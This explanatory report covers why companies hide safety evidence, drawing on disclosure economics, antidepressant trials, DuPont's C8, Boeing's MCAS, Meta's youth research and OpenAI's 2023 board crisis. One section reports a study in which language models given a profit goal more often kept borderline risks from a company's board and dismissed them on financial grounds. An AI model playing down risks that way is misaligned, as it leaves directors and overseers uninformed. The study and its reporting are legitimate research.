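Economists have a simple argument that companies will reveal safety evidence even if no law requires it. Suppose every company knows how safe its product is, on a scale from 0 to 100, and can prove it at no cost. It may stay silent but cannot lie. If all companies stay silent, buyers assume each is average, at 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers then know that the silent companies score between 0 and 50 and assume each is at 25, so those above 25 publish as well. This continues until every company except the least safe has published.

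Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this result, known as unraveling, in 1981. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that it holds when a company can prove any true claim. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure is still a possible outcome when publishing has a cost, as long as that cost never exceeds what the company's evidence is worth.

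The argument fails if a company may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none, a case Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose 200 companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and half of them have evidence. The 100 companies without evidence have to stay silent, and their average score is 50. A company with poor evidence can also stay silent, because outsiders cannot tell it apart from them.

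Let t be the safety level at which a company with evidence does equally well by publishing and by staying silent. About t of the 100 companies with evidence then stay silent, and their average is t/2. Buyers who reason correctly value a silent company at the average of everyone who is silent:

(100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t)

At the cut-off, this average equals t, so t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0 and t is about 41. A company at 30 stays silent and buyers treat it as a 41, while a company at 45 publishes. About 41 of the 100 companies with evidence hide it. This hurts the honest companies without evidence, because buyers value them at 41 when their average is 50.

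The more companies have evidence, the worse a result must be for a company to keep it secret. If 90% have evidence, the cut-off below which they stay silent falls to about 24, and at 99% it falls to about 9. A lab that publicly commits to running a particular test therefore makes its own silence about the result more suspicious, even if no law requires it to publish the score.

All of this assumes that buyers distrust silence as much as they should. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player or stay silent, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first earned more if the guess was high. Every first player had a number to show, so by the logic of unraveling, only those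 with a 1 should have stayed silent.

In practice, the first players showed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many of the second players were not suspicious enough of silence. The first players who withheld a number were right, on average, about how the second players would react. Suppose that every company has evidence, but buyers treat a silent company as a 30 on the scale from 0 to 100. Every company below 30 then stays silent, and buyers overvalue these companies by 15 points on average.

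Repeated feedback can correct the mistake. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* quotes Jin and her co-authors as concluding that market forces may be insufficient unless buyers learn of their errors quickly and precisely after each purchase. Customers get that kind of feedback about everyday failures, but they may never learn that a model could have helped someone make a biological weapon. A company is therefore least likely to lose business by staying silent about the rarest and worst dangers.

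### Choosing not to know

A company can also avoid bad results by not testing, and a requirement to publish can make that the more profitable choice. In an invented example, a safety test costs $2 million. A good result would bring in $10 million of extra sales, a bad one would lose $10 million if published, and the two are equally likely. If the company may keep a bad result secret, the test is worth $3 million to it on average (half of $10 million, minus the $2 million cost). If it must publish either result, the possible gain and loss cancel out and it loses $2 million on average, so it does not run the test. The example leaves out what the company might save by fixing a fault early, which can be reason enough to test.

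*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), by the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, describes another way a duty to disclose can discourage testing. Without the duty, a company that publishes nothing cannot convince buyers that it never ran the test. Buyers suspect it is hiding a bad result, so the company tests its product to prove them wrong. If the law requires companies to publish every result, buyers can infer that a law-abiding company that publishes nothing has not tested, so the company is under less pressure to test.

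Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, argue that buyers are better off if companies must reveal the information they have, but that companies gather more of it when they may keep bad results to themselves. Voluntary disclosure can therefore be better for society overall. In their 2006 working paper, the same holds if companies are liable only when they have been careless. If companies must pay for all the harm they cause, careless or not, the disclosure rule makes no difference. Such liability is a weaker remedy for AI labs, because a lab could not pay for the largest disasters.

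Some economic research supports disclosure duties. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who are allowed to stay silent spend too much on gathering information, and that compulsory disclosure by sellers is desirable. Whether a disclosure duty is desirable depends partly on whether the information has uses beyond helping the seller get a better price. Safety test results usually do, because a lab can use them to fix the model, so a disclosure duty that stopped labs from testing would cause a serious loss.

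Higher penalties for silence can lead to less disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a 2017 model by Dye in which a seller who hid bad news must compensate buyers who paid too much. The compensation works like insurance, so larger damages make buyers willing to pay more to a silent seller, and silence becomes more attractive.

A company may also be tempted to avoid written records of safety problems. Courts can order it to hand over its emails and test reports, and a careless company is in more legal trouble if it knew about the danger. A manager may therefore ask a tester to explain a worry over the phone. The next team then has no record of the problem, and directors have nothing to check the manager's account against.

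The obvious remedy is a rule that requires labs to test for dangers and keep a written record, as well as publish the results. This works only for dangers that someone thought to include in the rule. For the rest, the public depends on labs choosing to look for them, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they tested what their models could do to cryptography.

### Bad news that never reaches the board

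Evidence can also stay hidden without anyone deciding to hide it, if the people or systems that sort reports judge it not worth passing on. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, September 2026) tested how a profit goal affects this judgement when a language model makes it.

So gave eight models the role of a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each trial, a model read one document with an ambiguous warning sign: workplace accidents that had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, a cluster of near-accidents on one shift, or a chemical test score on the border between two hazard categories. In every document, an expert at the company offered a reassuring explanation. The model then rated the problem's severity and decided whether it needed the board's attention.

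Some models were given no goal. Others were told to maximise profit and reminded not to report routine matters or miss serious risks. A third version of the instructions also explained the consequences of both mistakes. Each combination was repeated 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials.

| Instructions | Recommended telling the board | Change in judgements that dismissed the risk |
|---|---|---|
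| No profit goal | 74.4% | – |
| Maximise profit | 60.5% | +6.8 percentage points |
| Maximise profit, with the costs of both mistakes | 66.0% | +5.4 percentage points |

The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of their written reasoning, with or without a profit goal. But the share that used financial arguments to dismiss the risk rose from 24% to 36% with a profit goal. In a follow-up with four models, So removed the reminder about routine matters, and a profit goal still made the models 8.3 points more permissive. Telling them to maximise growth made them 9.7 points more permissive, while a goal of safety alone made almost no difference.

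The averages combine very different results from individual models. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini became over 15 points more permissive, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model hardly changed. In a small additional test, the effect on o4-mini shrank from about 20 points to 3 when the model reasoned for longer. Newer models may therefore behave differently, and developers have begun to retire several of the models that So used.

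The experiment also has no right answers, because it deliberately used borderline cases, and a competent reviewer could reasonably have kept some of them from the board. When the danger was clear, every model reported it, whatever its goal. A real company would also have more documents and people who could ask questions. The results show that a company can change how many doubtful cases reach its directors by adding a single sentence about profit, even if nobody tells the model to play down risks. They do not show that a profit goal makes a model hide serious dangers, let alone that it has this effect on human managers.

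### How to test a claimed reason for secrecy

Outsiders cannot judge evidence they have not seen, but they can ask whether the secrecy fits the company's stated reason for it. The most useful check is whether the company lets a trusted outsider see the evidence. A company that fears attackers has reason to keep a method off the internet, but it could still show the method to a government expert with a security clearance. The cryptography findings meet this test fairly well. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Encryption Scare* reports that the chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet security company, said he had been briefed but could not share all the details. An outsider's confirmation is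 less convincing if the company chose and paid them, or if they are not allowed to publish their disagreement.

How much the company withholds also matters. If publishing a method would be dangerous, the company can still publish its conclusion, the size of the risk and what people should do about it. A company that withholds even the conclusion needs a further reason, such as that attackers could learn where to look from the conclusion alone.

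If a company keeps evidence secret to avoid helping attackers, that reason should also expire once organisations have replaced the vulnerable cryptography, because publishing the attack will then do much less harm. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, but they have not said whether or when they will publish their methods and the dates of their discoveries. A company that intends to publish later can name a date or a condition now, and let someone else hold a copy of the evidence until then.

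Finally, outsiders can compare how a company treats good and bad results. If it publishes a test score when one model does well, but cites security to withhold the score when the next model does badly on the same test, security is probably not the real reason. Outsiders can make this comparison only if they know the second test took place, so a company that wants to be believed should publish a list of the tests it has run, including those whose results it withholds.

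## What do other industries show about hidden safety evidence?

Drug trials are a rare case in which outsiders can compare the tests a company ran with the tests it published. To get a new drug approved in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials. But doctors mostly read about trials in journals, where companies don't have to publish their results.

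*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's records of trials for 12 antidepressants with the versions published in journals. The FDA had 74 trials on file and judged 38 of them favourable to the drug. All but one of those 38 were published. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and another 11 were published in a form that made the drug look successful. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked successful, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials favourable. The drugs' effect also looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

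These figures measure how much unfavorable evidence was missing from journals, which is not quite the same as how much the companies hid. Journal editors may have rejected dull results, and the study could not determine how much of the gap this explained. The regulator also had the evidence throughout, although doctors and patients did not.

In 2004, medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered before they began, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of results. Registration lets outsiders notice when a trial's results are missing, though it doesn't force anyone to write up a failure. In a follow-up study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

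| FDA's judgement of the trials | Published accurately | Published as favourable | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs, 38 favourable | 37 | – | 1 |
| Older drugs, 36 negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Newer drugs, 15 favourable | 15 | – | 0 |
| Newer drugs, 15 negative | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Accurate reporting of unfavourable trials rose from 11% to 47%, according to the follow-up, whose count differs from the original's by one trial. For the two failed trials still presented as successes, researchers had pooled the results in one paper and changed how they handled patients who dropped out, which made the combined result statistically significant.

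Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but they concede that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced it anyway. The authorities have hardly enforced the law, leaving more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected. The study also used a small sample and looked at whether the drugs worked, not whether they were safe.

An AI lab could register its safety tests the way drug companies register trials, by telling an outside body what it plans to test before it knows the result. This would be harder than registering a drug trial, which tests one fixed question over several weeks, because a lab tests many versions of a model and changes the tests as it goes. The lab could still register the main tests on which a release depends.

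### DuPont and C8

Chemical companies had a much looser duty to report. A 1976 US law let them keep using existing chemicals, and the regulator could restrict one only if it had evidence of a substantial risk. In practice, that evidence had to come from the companies. DuPont used one of these chemicals, C8 (also known as PFOA), to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used thousands of internal documents to work out what DuPont knew about C8 and whether polluting paid.

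DuPont's scientists knew by 1970 that C8 was highly toxic when inhaled, and by the end of that decade that it builds up in the body. In 1981, after its supplier 3M reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats, DuPont monitored the babies of seven workers who had handled C8 while pregnant. Two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. The company moved women out of the unit but told neither the authorities nor the neighbours. In 1984, its employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area and found C8 in it.

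That May, the heads of DuPont's business units met to decide what to do about C8. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop using it, but they worried about losing a very profitable business. Another option was to keep using C8 and burn the waste in an incinerator, which would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. They chose to continue without the incinerator, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

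Shapira and Zingales put a price on each side of this choice as of 1984:

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from using C8 | about $1.1 billion |
| Harm to health from using it without an incinerator | $369 million |
| Incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Legal penalties DuPont eventually paid | about $100 million |

The health figure is deliberately low, since it covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people who lived nearest the plant and leaves out all environmental damage. Even by this estimate, the incinerator would have cost about a twentieth as much as the harm.

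The penalties look small because they came so late. DuPont paid roughly $1.1 billion, mostly in settlements in 2005 and 2017. US government bills paid 9.8% interest in 1984, so a company that set aside about $100 million that year could have covered the full amount when it came due. For DuPont's shareholders, spending $18.8 million on the incinerator to avoid a possible $100 million loss was therefore worthwhile only if they thought the chance of being caught was above 19%.

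This calculation leaves out any damage to DuPont's reputation, so it makes silence look somewhat more attractive than it was. It also assumes that the incinerator would have spared DuPont all the penalties, which has the opposite effect.

Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have been below 19%, because the secret came out and became expensive only through four lucky events. A farming family whose cattle had died happened to find Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for in their files. DuPont's own lawyer had written frank emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people exposed to a toxin claim the cost of medical monitoring. Bilott's team used settlement money to pay for a health study of some 65,000 people. If each event had an even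 chance of happening, the chance of all four was about 6%.

A sceptic could object that the 6% covers only the route by which the secret did come out, and that a different lawyer or a former employee might have exposed DuPont another way. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to companies that handed in overdue reports on chemical risks. The agency received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Many companies had evidently withheld such evidence without being caught.

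DuPont also avoided learning more. In 1991, when its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". An in-house lawyer ran workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about C8.

The documents do not show that senior executives meant to poison people. A memo of the 1984 meeting records a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, though the memo omits important findings. Some executives may have believed the consensus view. But they rejected their own medical staff's advice because they wanted to protect a profitable product, so the case comes close to an override in the sense used here for AI labs.

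### What Boeing's engineers knew

Boeing never brought all the evidence together in one meeting. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. When the sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the software repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people on board.

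The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces who knew what. Democratic staff wrote it in harsh language, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a pilot will react within four seconds. In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which the software worked against the pilot, an employee raised the problem of faulty sensor readings, but colleagues discounted it. When asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, one engineer said he did not think so.

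Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016. He later told the committee's staff that he had not known that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the simulator test had gone so badly. Boeing had all of this information when he signed off the design.

Commercial pressure affected what Boeing told others. The company was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model, and managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if Boeing presented it as a new function. Within hours of the 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know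 that Boeing had just made the software more powerful. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Four of them knew about the ten-second test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the agency. The law did not require Boeing to disclose the test. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure. A randomised experiment with pollution auditors in India tested a similar conflict of interest.

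Less seems to have reached the board. According to JD Supra, shareholders who sued the directors and later settled for $237.5 million alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for monitoring aircraft safety. They also alleged that the directors ignored warning signs after the first crash, which would mean the board was uninformed only until then.

Boeing saved money and time while the FAA and the pilots knew little about MCAS. Investigators and whistleblowers made the records public only after two crashes. The motive is clearest for the decision to play down MCAS, because it is recorded in the minutes. For the design, the records are at least as consistent with a mixture of haste and honest misjudgement as with a decision to trade lives for money.

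### Meta's research on young users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, learned from its own researchers about possible harm to teenagers. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal and the US securities regulator. In a 2019 slide, researchers had told colleagues that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

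Meta answered that the figure concerned girls who already felt bad about their bodies. It also said that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. That is a fair objection to the headline number. The survey also relied on teenagers' own views of how Instagram affected them, which are weak evidence of its actual effects.

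A second study might have been stronger. In a court filing that became public in November 2025, US school districts and other plaintiffs alleged that Meta had dropped a 2020 project after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. A company can give that reason whether or not its study was flawed, so outsiders need the data to judge.

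Juries in two states found against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury decided that the company had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms and imposed $375 million in penalties. In Los Angeles, another found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. Meta rejected both verdicts. Neither jury had to decide why the 2020 project ended, so the claim that Meta suppressed it remains an allegation.

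Meta had a financial reason to keep the research secret, since it earns more from advertising when teenagers spend more time on its apps. The research became public because an employee took documents with her and courts could later demand more.

### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

People know about these three companies because the evidence came out and because someone was hurt, or says they were. Cases chosen that way cannot show how often companies hide safety evidence. Ten exposed scandals could mean 20 cases of concealment if half are eventually exposed, or 1,000 if only 1% are. Shapira and Zingales make no claim about how common DuPont's conduct was. They deliberately chose a respected company because theories of deterrence imply that such a company is among the least likely to behave that way.

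Hindsight also distorts these cases. Engineers raise many worries about a new aircraft, and investigators quote the ones that came true. An AI lab's files must also contain memos warning about models that turned out to be harmless, so a memo found after a disaster is weaker evidence than it seems. To judge it, one would have to know how many similar warnings the company received and what it did about the others. The antidepressant figures avoid both problems because the FDA's list included every trial, but they cover only one kind of drug.

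These cases resemble AI labs most closely in who holds the evidence. At all three companies, employees discovered the problem first, and the public depended on their employer to disclose it. The same is true of AI labs, where a tester's warning can get lost on its way to senior management as easily as it did at Boeing.

Shapira and Zingales conclude that fear for its reputation restrains a company when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not when it is delayed, dispersed and uncertain. A cyberattack that investigators trace to a particular model would be more like the plane crashes. Any harm chatbots do to their users' mental health would be more like C8, and a lab could profit for years before anyone proved it.

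Any customer can probe a released AI model and publish the result, whereas DuPont's neighbours could not test their water for a chemical they had never heard of. But customers can't probe models that a lab uses only internally, or test the safeguards around those models.

AI labs also talk about the dangers of their technology far more than these companies did. DuPont numbered the copies of a 1994 memo on C8 and had its readers return them for shredding, while Anthropic lists human extinction among the risks in its share prospectus. This is a real difference, but a general warning does a lab little harm and may even make its product look powerful. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level is a more meaningful disclosure, because it was specific and came with restrictions. But it was about what the model could do. A lab has much less to gain from publishing a result like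 Boeing's ten-second test, which was about whether a protection would work.

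## What did OpenAI's 2023 board crisis show about a board's power?

On Friday, 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, so the episode is a good test of how much power that right gives a board in practice.

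### A board that answered to no shareholders

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business at the time, and its board governed all of the organisation's activities, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced Altman's dismissal. Investors could not vote the directors out. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders who held no shares in the company. Sutskever and the three outsiders formed the majority that dismissed Altman.

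A nonprofit's directors can replace a chief executive without proving misconduct. According to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, nonprofit expert David Schizer testified that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important responsibility of a board, and that the board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Schizer was a witness for Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor and sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. OpenAI won the trial in May 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) notes, but the case made public many of the documents and much of the testimony about Altman's dismissal.

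### From dismissal to return

The technology news site GeekWire used more than 200 documents, many of them from the lawsuit, to reconstruct what happened. On Thursday night the four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would take over the next day. At noon on Friday they told Altman, and OpenAI published the announcement immediately. The announcement said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no example.

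Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard the news from Murati 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. He resigned from the company within hours, as did the head of research and several other researchers.

On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later confirmed under oath that the company had estimated the cost of taking on OpenAI's team at about $25 billion, to cover their pay and the shares OpenAI had promised them. On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who had been trying to rehire Altman, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

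Hundreds of employees then signed an open letter calling for Altman and Brockman to return, and many threatened to move to Microsoft. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal, as Fortune (2023) reported, so the board's four-person majority lost a member. Toner later accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to reinstate Altman.

By Tuesday the two sides were negotiating over who would sit on a new board. Altman texted Microsoft's executives for their views, and GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* lists the names they discussed. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, that Altman had started the discussion, and that the board could have ignored his objections. Neither joined the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann,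 whom Nadella had suggested, became a director the following March.

Altman came back under a board of three: Bret Taylor as chair, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to stay. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, according to the messages OpenAI published on his return. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

### Why the right to dismiss was not enough

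OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake because much of their pay was equity, a share in the company's future value, which they had few chances to sell. After the board dismissed Altman, investors began to pull out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. After he returned, employees could sell shares in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Ignoring any dilution from new shares, a stake worth $1 million at the old valuation was now worth about $2.8 million, but it might have been worth nothing if the company had collapsed.

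Microsoft's offer meant that employees risked little by threatening to leave. An employee who had signed the letter would keep her shares if the board gave way. Otherwise, she could expect a job at Microsoft, which was prepared to match what she had lost. Refusing to sign gained her little, because one engineer's loyalty to the board could not save the company. Employees could therefore have reason to sign even if they had no view on whether Altman had been honest.

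Employees therefore had a financial reason to sign, but that doesn't show what each of them was thinking. Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty. Others may have been angry that the board had put their work at risk without telling them why.

Microsoft also had a strong interest in the outcome. In January 2023, its president sent its board a memo that projected a $92 billion return on the $13 billion Microsoft was investing in OpenAI, GeekWire reported from the trial. Nadella confirmed the figures but said the return could just as easily have been zero. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its access to servers.

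The directors could appoint a new chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for him. If they had refused to reinstate Altman, many of OpenAI's researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, which has no nonprofit controlling it. The employees' threat to leave worked even on directors who had no shares to lose, because a director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have decided that taking Altman back was better than losing the researchers to Microsoft.

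### What the directors say they were not told

Former directors, colleagues and journalists have since supplied the examples that the announcement left out, but the evidence for them varies. Below, "documented" means that a record exists or both sides accept the point, "sworn" means that a witness stated it under oath, and "alleged" means that it comes only from press accounts or a lawyer's claims. Musk's lawyers, who were trying to win a case against his competitor, chose which witnesses and exhibits to present.

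The best-supported example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner and McCauley testified that nobody told them in advance and that they learned of it from social media. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* quotes Toner as saying she was not surprised because she was used to the board "not being ... informed about things". Altman accepts that he probably did not email the board about the release, which supports their account. He described ChatGPT as a research preview that used existing technology, and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. His answer is reasonable, since few people expected the preview to become so popular. But if management alone decides which releases are important enough to mention, the board cannot check that judgement.

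A more serious allegation is that Altman gave OpenAI's directors false information about safety approvals. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed models before release. According to a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The account remains unconfirmed. If it is true, the false information was worse than none, because it gave the directors no reason to ask whether the safety checks had taken place.

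The directors also learned late that Microsoft had released an early version of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, reports that an employee asked McCauley as she left a board meeting whether she knew about "the breach" in India. According to the passage, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that the breach was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft skipped the review, and the complaint against Altman is that he did not report it. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, gave sworn evidence about the launch at the trial, but Altman's silence about it is only alleged. TechCrunch's trial report, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety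 record under the microscope*, lists the launch among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

The evidence on GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI announced shortly before the crisis, conflicts. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Murati gave sworn testimony about what appears to be the same episode. She said she checked Altman's account with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and found that the two men had told her different things. To be safe, she made sure the model went through "the board", which probably means the joint safety board. If so, her testimony supports the claim that Altman misrepresented the rules but contradicts the claim that the model was released without a safety review.

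A review by the joint board was also a limited safeguard. Toner said in her deposition that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. Whether a model passed or skipped the review did not settle whether it was safe. The disputed approvals matter mainly because the directors had few other ways to learn what OpenAI was releasing.

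Other complaints concern Altman's dealings with colleagues. McCauley testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough for the board to do its job. The TechCrunch report also says that he lied to another director by claiming that McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman was at times deceptive and would tell one person one thing and another the opposite.

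The directors also did not know that Altman had privately promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign as chief executive if they both asked him to. All three confirmed the promise to the New Yorker, though Brockman called it informal and said Altman had offered it for purely altruistic reasons. The promise gave two people who worked under Altman a power that the board thought was its own.

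Altman denies being dishonest. At the trial he said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow recounts that Altman has also called himself a people pleaser and said this has caused him problems. After interviewing more than a hundred people, Farrow and Marantz found many small incidents, some of them trivial, that had led colleagues to stop relying on what Altman told them, but no single piece of decisive evidence.

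Several senior people reached the same conclusion about Sam Altman, which is some evidence that it was right. But Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati had compared notes before the dismissal, so their accounts are not independent. According to Tech Brew, Dario Amodei had written years earlier, while still at OpenAI, that the company's problem was "Sam himself". He reached that view separately, though he now runs OpenAI's main competitor.

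### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023, a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out why the board had dismissed Altman. Both men got their seats through a deal that Altman had helped negotiate, which is a reason to doubt their independence. But they were not obviously his allies. Microsoft's president had warned Altman that Summers was "so mercurial" and would be deciding his future, and Altman grumbled about the arrangement before accepting it.

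WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of about 400 words. According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers, and the board's announcement had described its reasons accurately. The summary also included findings that the directors had acted within their discretion but in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

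That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it is not required to. Gerut (2024) observed at the time, in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, that the summary also does not explain what had destroyed the directors' trust. Readers cannot tell whether WilmerHale investigated the claim about the three approvals or whether it believed the claim.

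OpenAI never published a full report of the lawyers' investigation, and it seems nobody wrote one. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) said the lawyers had submitted a report, but two years later the New Yorker found that the investigation had produced nothing in writing beyond the published summary. Altman told the magazine he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said doubts about the review might make another one necessary.

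In 2024, Taylor and Summers publicly rejected Toner's and McCauley's account of events and defended the review by pointing to how many people WilmerHale had interviewed. A board can have legitimate reasons to take its lawyers' findings orally. Witnesses may speak more freely if their words will not appear in a report, and opponents in a lawsuit cannot demand a written report if there isn't one. But directors who join later have to rely on colleagues' memories of the briefing, and outsiders have only the summary.

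The secrecy also made the review less useful to OpenAI. Before the trial, Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI wanted to show the jury a one-sided summary while limiting their ability to examine the investigation behind it, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026). *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation. The judge reasoned that allowing the second claim would require a "mini-trial" on the investigation, but she did not rule that the review was flawed.

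### Why the board lost

The Harvard Law Review chapter blames commercial interests. It builds on the work of Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who also co-wrote the DuPont study. Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for public companies' tendency to abandon their social aims. Suppose a company pollutes less than the law allows, and a bidder offers shareholders a higher price because it plans to pollute more. A small shareholder knows his decision will hardly affect the outcome, so he does not feel responsible for the pollution and sells. Directors who foresee such a bid give up the clean policy themselves to keep control of the company.

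OpenAI had protected itself against this kind of pressure, since no shareholder could vote out the board or sell the company without the board's consent. But the chapter argues that OpenAI became vulnerable in another way by giving a stake in its profits to groups it could not replace. These "superstakeholders," as the chapter calls them, were employees with rare skills and Microsoft, which supplied the computers. An ordinary shareholder who disagrees with the board can only sell, whereas these groups could shut the company down by leaving. The chapter acknowledges that its account of what happened inside OpenAI is speculative.

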